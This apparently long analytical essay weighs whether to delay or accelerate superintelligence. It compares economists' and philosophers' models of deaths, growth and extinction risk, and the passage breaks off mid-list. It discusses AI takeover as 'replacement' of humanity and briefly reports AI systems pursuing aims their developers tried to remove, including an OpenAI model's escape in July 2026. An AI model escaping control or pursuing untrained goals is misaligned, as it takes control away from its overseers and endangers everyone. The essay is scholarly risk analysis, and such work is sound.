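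The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible in this century unless scientists learn to slow ageing itself. They found that life expectancy in the countries where people live longest had risen more slowly since 1990 than before. They expected no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men in most countries to reach 100. The United Nations also projects slower gains worldwide. Global life expectancy rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, to 73.3, and is projected to rise at about half that pace to 77.4 in 2054 (own calculation of pace).

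These forecasts extend past trends, none of which include work by a superintelligence, so they can't show that one would fail. But they show that ordinary medical progress is slowing in the countries that have already made the easy gains. That makes Amodei's forecast of a century of progress at the old pace ambitious, even before accounting for any speed-up from AI.

Bostrom's 1,400 years is far more than any trend could produce. He calls the figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent infections, accidents and suicides, and people might one day keep backup copies of their minds. But it is conservative only if one already accepts that AI will stop ageing. Olshansky's work is a reason not to be certain of that, and Bostrom's model omits the chance that a launch goes safely but ageing proves very hard to treat.

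### Driverless cars

Andreessen's first example of deaths that AI could prevent is deaths in car crashes. The World Health Organization puts traffic deaths at about 1.19 million a year, which is just under 2% of ordinary mortality. In this case there is good evidence that AI can save lives.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving, up to January 2025, with the record of human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury. The distance was too short to measure deaths separately. American drivers kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so one would expect only 0.7 deaths over that distance (own calculation). Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that American regulators require.

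If every vehicle in the world were that much safer, about a million fewer people would die on the roads each year. That is a long way off, because more than nine in ten road deaths happen in poor and middle-income countries, where many victims are on foot or on motorcycles and the roads are very different from those of Phoenix or San Francisco. People also keep their cars for a decade or more, and a driverless taxi costs far more than a second-hand motorcycle.

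Too much caution can still cause deaths. In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND found that allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of its scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some of them over the following decades. Slightly safer cars prevent some crashes at once, and companies can use the experience to improve the next version.

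This is the kind of calculation Andreessen's claim needs, because it specifies a policy, a period and a number of deaths. It supports him against regulators who demand near-perfect driverless cars, but gives much less support to a fast launch of general AI. Driving is a task for narrow AI, which most proposals for a pause would leave alone. RAND's advice to start early and learn from mistakes also works because the mistakes are small. A bad driverless car kills a few people, and then its makers can correct the fault. Someone who thinks a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everybody can accept RAND's argument and still want to wait.

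Reducing friendly fire, another of Andreessen's examples, may not need general AI either, since armies could do it with better systems for recognising their own troops.

### Vaccines and drugs

Narrow AI is also useful in medicine. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and biologists around the world now use its results. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid vaccine built around a protein particle that researchers at the University of Washington designed with specialised software. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to design two new antibiotics, which worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA, a dangerous skin and blood infection.

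None of these projects needed general AI, and they used far less computing power than companies use to train the largest language models. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore not have stopped them, but a ban on all advanced chips or on research into better algorithms might have.

Narrow and general systems are harder to separate in practice, because scientists increasingly use general-purpose models to write code, read papers and plan experiments. If work on more capable models were paused, scientists would keep the current ones, which are already useful, but lose whatever the next ones could have added. That loss is one of the harms of a delay, though nobody has a good estimate of it.

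A delay would cause fewer deaths if narrow AI prevented some in the meantime. If it lowered the death rate by a quarter, from 0.76% to 0.57%, the launch threshold in Bostrom's model would fall from 6.1% to 4.5%, and the best wait starting from a 20% risk would grow from 11 years to 14 (own calculation, with constant death rates and 10% safety progress). A quarter is a lot to expect in a short time, but slower progress would also make the best launch date later.

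### Ageing

The best reply is that cars and vaccines are the easy cases. Narrow AI may help doctors treat one disease after another without extending lives much. In 1990 demographers estimated that ending all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved are old and would soon die of something else. Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing to add decades.

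The biologist Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, attributes about two-thirds of the world's deaths to ageing, or about 41 million of the 62 million each year. An accelerationist could concede that narrow AI could prevent every death from crashes and infections, and still argue that general AI is the only realistic hope for those 41 million people.

There are good reasons to think ageing is too hard for narrow AI. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades, and its task was clearly defined. Ageing involves many processes in every organ, and researchers disagree about which matter most. No comparable dataset shows which treatments slow ageing in people. Someone has to do the general scientific work of deciding what to measure, designing experiments and making sense of conflicting results.

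But the same difficulties would slow a general AI down. It couldn't learn from data that nobody has collected, and it would have to wait for the results of its experiments. To find out whether a treatment adds 20 years to human life, researchers must either follow people for decades or find a reliable early sign of slower ageing. A superintelligence might quickly discover such a sign, and it might also find that simulations can replace many of the experiments. Nobody knows whether it would, so the 41 million is an upper limit on the deaths from ageing that a year's delay could cause, rather than an estimate, and it assumes that the number of deaths stays the same.

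How much of that would be lost also depends on when the pause comes. Bostrom mentions that a breakthrough against ageing could come from specialised uses of general AI that don't require its full release. If the pause came after general AI existed, its developers could let it work on ageing under close supervision while they studied whether it was safe. This would carry some risk because a system that designs drugs has to be able to influence the world outside the laboratory. But patients would lose only the extra progress that unrestricted research would have made. If the pause began before general AI existed, patients would have to rely on narrow AI, current general-purpose models and human scientists.

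## Do economists' models of growth and extinction risk agree?

Someone who doubts that AI will do much against ageing can still argue for speed on the grounds that it reduces the risk of catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes that argument mathematically. It leaves out ordinary deaths, models how the pace of technology affects the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, and concludes that a faster pace usually lowers that chance. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks instead how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. He usually finds that they should accept only a small one, unless AI also lengthens lives.

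### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the yearly risk of extinction depends only on the level of technology. Some inventions raise that risk, such as tools for engineering germs, and others lower it, such as better vaccines. If progress never stops, humanity passes through each level once. The total risk at each level is the yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there, so faster progress lowers the total by shortening that time.

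Suppose that three stages of technology lie ahead, each lasting 20 years, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, and that humanity is safe afterwards. The chance of extinction along the way is

1 − e^−(20 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.003 + 20 × 0.001) = 9.5%

If progress runs twice as fast, each stage lasts ten years and the chance falls to 4.9% (own calculation). But people alive at the time might see only the harm, because the most dangerous stage would begin sooner and raise their risk over the first 20 years from 2.0% to 3.9%.

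Speed helps in this way only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it always stays above some positive minimum, humanity will eventually die out at any speed. A permanent halt is therefore fatal, because it keeps the hazard at its current level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a halt to sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

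2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, uses this result to argue against pauses in general, concluding that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true of a permanent freeze, but a five-year freeze adds five years of risk at today's level, or about 0.4% on Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI (own calculation).

### Why the danger might be temporary

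Writers from the astronomer Carl Sagan to Ord have described the present as a "time of perils", a temporary period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why the hazard might fall and such a period might end.

They imagine a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky production method or paying for disease surveillance. As people grow richer, additional goods matter less to them and they have more to lose by dying. A society therefore accepts dangerous technologies while it is poor and pays to control them once it is rich. Risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about pollution. Expected growth lowers risk even before it arrives, because a better future justifies more protection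 today.

How fast the risk falls depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the planner keeps wanting more goods and never cuts the hazard quickly enough.

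Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example with γ at 1.5 and a current hazard of about 0.1% a year, the figure from the Stern Review. The hazard rises for about 25 years, to just under 0.2%, and then declines. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is 65%. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and the temporary period lasts for centuries (own calculation from their formula and inputs).

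In the same example, a jump that puts all technology ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Permanently doubling the speed of progress would raise it from 65% to at least 81% (own calculation, the square root of 0.65). A delay in AI is much more like the ten-year jump in reverse than like a permanent change in speed. If all technology stood still for a year, the chance of survival would fall by about 0.07 points, and the year would be worthwhile if it lowered the transition risk by slightly more than 0.1 points. Carlsmith reached nearly the same figure with simple arithmetic, so for a short delay the mathematics adds little to Binder's simpler model.

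Aschenbrenner published an earlier version in 2020. The philosopher David Thorstad considered it the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. But he objected that its danger came from consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. In the 2024 version, the hazard rises with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

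### When faster progress raises the risk

The result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen otherwise with an example in which technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve at their own pace. After t years the hazard is proportional to

(1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

where k measures how fast technology advances. If k is below 1, the risks of all future years add up to a finite total and humanity may survive. If an acceleration pushes k above 1, the total becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain.

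Bad policy can also reverse the result. The planner in the model eventually spends the right amount on safety, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing technology could lower total risk if real governments fail badly enough for long enough.

Transition risk is the risk of disaster from developing new inventions. If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, its timing doesn't change that risk. If inventions are more dangerous when they arrive in quick succession, faster progress raises the risk unless safety policy responds strongly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner who already spends money on safety would often respond strongly enough, because one measure can protect against several dangers at once. For example, testing sewage can reveal a germ from any laboratory. They acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this effect, which doesn't apply to equipment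 that each laboratory needs for itself.

In the December version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". According to passages that 2PM quotes, this rate can have an upper limit if rushing experiments makes them disproportionately dangerous. The rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

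### Does AI meet those conditions?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 conference slides, titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, give building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk, which comes from taking a step in development rather than from the time spent between steps. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, uses their work to warn against slowing AI but treats the danger as one that accumulates over time. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time at risk. That would be right if the danger came from living with half-finished systems, but not if it came from the last step.

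Suppose such a step is added to the three-stage example and carries a one-off risk of 10% at ordinary speed. Doubling the speed of progress then raises the total risk if it pushes the one-off risk above 14.4% (own calculation: 1 − 0.9 × e^(−0.05)). If two well-timed extra years would cut the risk by a third or a half, as Greenblatt guessed, skipping them would raise a 10% risk to 15% or 20%, which is enough to reverse the result.

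It is less clear whether faster AI would speed up everything else evenly. An AI that did all kinds of research would advance vaccines and safety work along with weapons, which comes close to the even speed-up the model requires. But clinical trials, treaties and factories would not speed up by the same amount. Much other technology would also keep advancing during a pause in AI alone, so the pause would do less harm than the standstill in the calculation above.

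The assumption of good policy looks weakest where companies or states compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though achieving general AI has a negative expected value. Mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public project can help in some cases. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, argued similarly that wealth alone doesn't make states careful, because a country that fears conquest will pay for dangerous weapons however rich it is.

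Even where the assumptions hold, the model doesn't count against every restriction on AI. Banning a risky use of technology is one of the sacrifices the planner makes for safety, and growth lowers risk partly by bringing such bans sooner. A rule against deploying superintelligence until researchers understand it could be such a ban. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of the view that society should never give up much for safety, and write that their paper provides no reasons for that view.

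### How long should the AI run?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, begins with a model in which a planner decides how long to leave an AI switched on. The AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average, but each year of use brings a 1% chance of killing everybody, a figure Jones says he made up.

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

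v ≤ g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States, because official figures imply that a year of life is worth $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. Richer people value their lives more, and the higher γ is, the sooner that happens.

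| γ | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. The 33% therefore depends heavily on the yearly risk, which nobody knows to within a factor of two. Jones also notes that poor people would reasonably accept larger gambles than rich people, because extra income matters more to them. The average American's choice is therefore not a good guide to what the world would choose.

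Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a similar divide in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner tolerates very little extinction risk if γ is above 1 and much more if it is 1 or below.

### What longer lives add

In Jones's second model the risk comes all at once, as in most discussions of superintelligence, and people either launch the AI or never do. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100. He then considers an AI that also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200.

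Jones doesn't report what the medical benefit would justify by itself, but his formula gives it. The welfare of the population is proportional to

(6 + k)/(0.01 + m) − k/(0.01 + m + g/k), with k = 1/(γ − 1)

where m is the death rate, g is the growth rate and the first 0.01 in each denominator is the discount rate after allowing for births. The highest tolerable risk is 1 minus welfare without AI divided by welfare with it. The third column below is this report's own calculation, and the rest are Jones's results.

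| γ | Growth of 10% only | Halved death rate only | Both | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 27% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy in a year. That limit doesn't apply to living longer, so halving the death rate would alone justify a risk of about one in four in every row. Halving is a lot to assume, but with γ at 2, cutting the death rate by only a tenth would justify a risk of 5.2%, slightly above the risk that fivefold growth would justify (own calculation).

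Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious only when AI brings no medical benefit. With very little discounting, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption then falls to 3.1% if γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean ever more people, and he chooses a discount rate at which the value of that growing population is almost infinite. The 91% reflects these two choices more than the medical benefit. In a simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

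Jones notes that it may be best to delay the AI until research can't lower the risk any further, but he doesn't model this. Tom Houlden modeled it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), a forum post that extends Jones's work. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses, and the corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases.

Jones's formula can also produce a best date if the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. With γ at 2, the launch threshold is

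p* = (0.02V − V′ − u)/(0.02V − V′ + rV)

where V is the value of a safe launch, V′ is its yearly rise as consumption grows during the wait, u is the value of a year of life before the launch, and r is 0.105. If AI brings both faster growth and a halved death rate, V is about 459, V′ 0.15 and u 6.1. The threshold is then 5.1% and the best wait is about six and a half years. If AI brings only faster growth, the figures are 345, 0.11 and 6.35, the threshold is 1.0% and the best wait is about 22 years (own calculations). The first threshold is close to the 6.1% that Bostrom's formula gives with the real death rate, although Jones assumes far smaller medical gains. Discounting doesn't explain this by itself. Jones's people also lose more ordinary life by dying in a failed launch, because they can expect to live to 100 without AI.

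### Paying for safety

People can also lower the risk by spending money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, draft of March 2025) starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. That figure holds even if future generations are given no weight.

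It is hard to know how much spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. He finds the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. Across ten million simulations with other inputs, the best share averages 8.1%, and it is zero in a third of them.

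Spending 15.8% of income looks too high on Jones's own inputs. Over ten years it costs each person about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. That reduction is worth only 0.6 years of consumption, using his value of 180 years per life. Jones appears to compare one year's cost with ten years' benefit. If this were corrected, even the first dollar would buy only about 60 cents' worth of safety. But if the risk were 5%, the low end of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the first dollar would buy about three dollars' worth (own calculations).

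So Jones's case for large spending holds only if the risk is above 1% or research works better than he assumes. In later slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he calls $100 billion a year easy to justify and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety, since AI companies don't bear the risk they impose on everyone else.

### What decides between the models

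Both models rest on the idea that as people get richer, they value additional goods less and staying alive more. Jones's planner therefore refuses to take the risk, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends on safety, using the wealth that growth provides. The models reach different conclusions about speed mainly because a society that stagnates faces no danger of extinction in Jones's models but is certain to go extinct eventually in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

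Jones's omission is easy to repair by supposing that a safe launch also removed Ord's background hazard, lowering m by 0.077 percentage points. With γ at 2, that alone would justify a one-off risk of 4.0%, or 0.06% if we use the superforecasters' summed hazard of 0.0012% instead (own calculations). On Ord's estimates, protection from other catastrophes is worth almost as much as fivefold growth, but a halved death rate is worth over six times as much as that protection.

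The danger from AI itself gives no reason to hurry in Jones's models or in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in Jones's first model, a given amount of AI progress carries the same total risk at any speed. In his second model, the risk is fixed. In their own model, the effect of speed on total risk depends on how much more dangerous fast development is than slow development, which they don't try to measure for AI. Unlike Binder's and Bostrom's models, none of these includes researchers who make a launch safer with each year of work.

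The economists also count deaths differently. Jones treats the death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would make them more cautious. Because he treats the two as equal, a cure for common diseases can justify a one-in-four chance of ending humanity in his model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead measure humanity's chance of survival, so in their model such a cure can't justify any risk of extinction.

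## How does the answer depend on whose lives count?

The economists' different ways of counting deaths reflect an old disagreement in ethics. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count. Extinction would then be bad because it would kill eight billion people, each of whom would lose no more than someone of the same age who dies of cancer. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well, so the loss from extinction also includes the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

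The same inputs can therefore lead to opposite advice. The 10% transition risk justified waiting 25 years for humanity's sake, but no wait in Bostrom's model. Even with realistic death rates, it would justify waiting only four or five years in that model (own calculation).

The table shows how long a delay would be worth accepting if it cut the transition risk from 10% to 9%.

| What counts | Longest delay worth accepting |
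|---|---|
| Lives of existing people, if AI would end ordinary mortality | 1.3 years |
| Humanity's survival, with Ord's background hazard | 14 years |
| Humanity's survival, with the superforecasters' summed hazard | About 900 years |
| Number of future lives, with no other dangers | Over 10 million years |

The first three rows are our own calculations. One percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths, and ordinary mortality reaches that number in 1.3 years. The next two rows use ln(0.91/0.90)/h, where h is the background hazard. If AI would prevent only a tenth of ordinary deaths, the figure in the first row rises to 13 years, almost the same as the second. So the choice between the two views matters most to people who expect AI medicine to prevent a large share of deaths.

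### Astronomical waste

The last row comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which at first seems to argue for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might conclude that speed matters most.

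Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should above all minimise existential risk. He argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would destroy. If civilisation could last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years.

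The same paper has a short section on the person-affecting view, which gives almost no weight to future people. Any large policy changes who has children and when, so different people are born, and the policy can't have made their lives worse because they would not have existed without it. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. Bostrom compares preventing this with fighting poverty and disease, and finds no easy answer about which should come first. But he thinks it unreasonable to put the chance that a breakthrough, such as a cure for ageing, will come in time for people alive today below 1%. They would have to survive until then, which is a reason for speed, but they would need to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

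Bostrom's 2026 paper puts numbers on that balance, so it doesn't contradict his earlier one. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, which he admits may never get done. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this order of publication in his 2026 reply, *Full speed ahead!*, writing that Bostrom must take responsibility for what he publishes now and what he postpones to a future that may never come.

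### Barnett's case against the longtermist argument

Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future matter enormously, and many of them cite *Astronomical Waste* as a reason to slow AI. Barnett (2026) makes three main points against this argument in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*.

He argues first that nobody can predict such distant effects. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data, and hardly anyone would support a ruinous war because of its supposed benefits over a billion years. He thinks we can forecast AI's effects well enough to act on them only for people alive today, such as better medicine and greater wealth.

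Next, Barnett distinguishes AI from an asteroid. An asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but an AI that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build its own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would kill eight billion people but wouldn't leave the universe empty, so the enormous numbers in *Astronomical Waste* wouldn't apply. Some people reply that the machines might have no conscious experience, in which case their civilisation would be worth nothing. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains should produce experiences that matter. Even if he is wrong about this, he says, supporters of delay would have to show that it changes who controls the distant future, not just that it postpones a takeover by machines.

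If we leave out the astronomical number of possible future lives, we have to weigh the lives AI might take against the lives it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in the meantime. (At today's death rate, the figure is about 620 million.) As the table shows, waiting ten years for a one-point reduction is far too long if only existing people count, but barely acceptable if the priority is humanity's survival and we use Ord's estimates.

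Barnett also doubts that a delay would achieve even that much, because he expects AI to become safer through use, as aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia did. He sees no evidence that current models' good behaviour is deceptive. More generally, he prefers a presumption of liberty to one of caution, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly.

### Replies to Barnett

Readers of the post replied that some distant effects are easier to predict than others. Charlie Guthmann wrote that an observer five million years ago couldn't have predicted much about human history, but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees. Extinction is the clearest example of a predictable effect, since an extinct species will have no descendants. Guthmann also accused Barnett of treating the harms as unknowable but the benefits as assured. He expected new drugs to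 take at least seven years to win approval, even if AI invented them instantly.

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, objected that replacement makes the distant future irrelevant only if a universe run by machines would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. If it would be even slightly better or worse, he argued, the difference in value would be astronomical. Barnett answered that this assumes people who prevent a takeover now will keep control forever, when they may only postpone the loss. Denkenberger agreed that an eventual loss was likely, but replied that even if its probability were 99.9999999%, the remaining chance of lasting human control would be worth an astronomical amount.

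With odds that small, the reply is not very convincing. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against relying on tiny probabilities multiplied by gigantic numbers, which resembles Pascal's wager. But someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of keeping control permanently isn't relying on a tiny probability, and Barnett gives no strong reason to rule out a chance that high.

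Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a plague that killed everyone before machines could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail, leaving no machines to succeed humanity. Dylan Richardson doubted that the machines would necessarily build a civilisation, because their minds could be much stranger than Barnett imagines.

The idea of replacement could also give someone an impersonal reason to hurry, which goes further than Barnett's argument. If machines would be equally valuable successors, a plague or nuclear war that ended both humanity and AI would be an astronomical loss, but an AI takeover would not. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that machines would be equally valuable.

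Barnett is probably right that supporters of delay have to show that it would lower the risk. But the evidence on how AI behaves is less reassuring than he suggests. Häggström cites a growing number of experiments and real incidents in which AI systems pursued aims their developers had tried to train out of them. The OpenAI model's escape in July 2026 came after Barnett's post. Such incidents don't prove that a pause would help, but they give researchers specific problems to work on during one.

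### A little concern for the future

Someone can care mostly about living people and still give some weight to later generations. One reader of Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. In the basic model, with a 20% risk and safety progress of 10% a year, this lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years. Remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6% (own calculation). With a death rate that starts at the real 0.76% and rises as people age, the same sacrifice allows a wait of about 22 years (own calculation), close to the 25 years that is best under the impersonal view with a 10% risk.

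The sacrifice is large in absolute terms, since 10% of 1,120 years is 112 years, longer than most lives. But it shows how much Bostrom's short waits depend on assuming that nobody cares about future people at all.

Readers of the paper argued about whether people do care about future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, pointed to climate policies aimed decades ahead and plans to store nuclear waste for centuries. He also thought nearly any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the last generation lived happily. In his view, governments focus on the near future because the distant future is hard to predict.

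Another reader thought people's behaviour suggested otherwise. Birth rates are falling worldwide, political debate is almost entirely about the living, and emissions keep rising despite decades of concern about the climate. The reader also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on preventing climate change, and leave their successors large debts. He thought concern for existing citizens described governments' behaviour less badly than equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

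Much of this evidence doesn't address Habryka's claim. He agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but denied that they would be indifferent to extinction so long as everyone alive died happy. Falling birth rates are weak evidence of such indifference, since a couple can decide against a third child and still want humanity to continue. The Schubert study is more relevant, but its results depended on the framing. Many more participants found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider its long-term consequences or told them that the future would otherwise be very good.

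### What else do people want?

Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than years of healthy life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that love for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, but love for parents and grandparents is a reason to hurry, and the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world, since most of its technology is already a mystery to them. He accepted that he had left out the wish for the world not to end, and assigned it to the impersonal analysis, which he has not written. That is an odd place for it, because people alive now have that wish.

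Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim hopes of immortality. With Bostrom's simplest figures, people with 40 years left should accept such a gamble if the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or 2.9%. By that standard, people should have refused most alchemists' potions. But they should have accepted one with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all, and if our ancestors had done so, we would probably not exist.

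Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a position they don't fully hold. He said his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide. Habryka answered that the paper often states its conclusions without making them conditional on the position it examines, for example when it calls surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence.

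The reader who called it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity to give the rest long lives also compared that massacre with a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone. Existing people have the same life expectancy in both cases, but the massacre leaves survivors who can have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the launch. The reader concluded that since the massacre is plainly unacceptable, the launch must be too. The argument also applies at lower risks. A launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone would correspond to killing 1.5 billion people for the benefit of the others (own calculation).

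Bostrom answered that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected results were identical. He added that a massacre creates a terrible inequality between the dead and the survivors, whereas a launch gives everybody the same outcome. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but they rely on moral ideas that his models leave out. If we include such ideas, it also matters whether people agreed to take the risk.

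### Consent

In his reply, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he considers excessive.

Häggström's 2025 paper begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks the passengers, whereas the head of an AI company has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at risk. The analogy favours caution as much as Bostrom's surgery analogy favours speed, because five minutes is a trivial gain. Häggström acknowledges that the potential benefits of AI are far greater, but says that many more lives are also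 at stake.

Doctors usually ask each patient for informed consent, and Häggström explains why this doesn't work for technologies that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would block almost every large project. If a majority decides, the minority can't opt out, so "consent" no longer fits. He proposes democratic approval instead, through elections in which the danger from AI is a central issue and voters understand it.

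A defender of speed could reply that patients who would die during a delay haven't consented to that either. But if only new risks need approval, the two cases differ, because disease kills people without anyone choosing to launch it. The reply is stronger against a government that bans a treatment people want than against a company that waits. Neither children nor future people can vote. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can study the effects of each choice without settling who should make it, and that the real decision probably won't be made through the most legitimate process.

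The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström reports that Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. If waiting can make AI safer, that 2% shouldn't be judged against Ord's 7% for a century of other dangers, because the alternative to launching now isn't a century without AI. Binder's formula, which allows for waiting, gave a launch threshold of only about 0.7% on Ord's estimates.

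Häggström adds that the risk could recur with every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases (own calculation). He gives no figure of his own, saying only that it is far below the current danger, which he puts above 10%. He has also stopped using the longtermist argument, because he thinks a threat to everyone alive is reason enough to act. So some people who don't want to hurry also argue from the person-affecting view.

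### Old and young, sick and healthy

Interests conflict even among existing people. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

He argues that this favours speed if we give extra weight to the worst-off, a position called prioritarianism. By his account, people in poor countries have less time to wait because they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger.

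The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers several answers:

- People with few years left are worst off. This favours the old and therefore speed.
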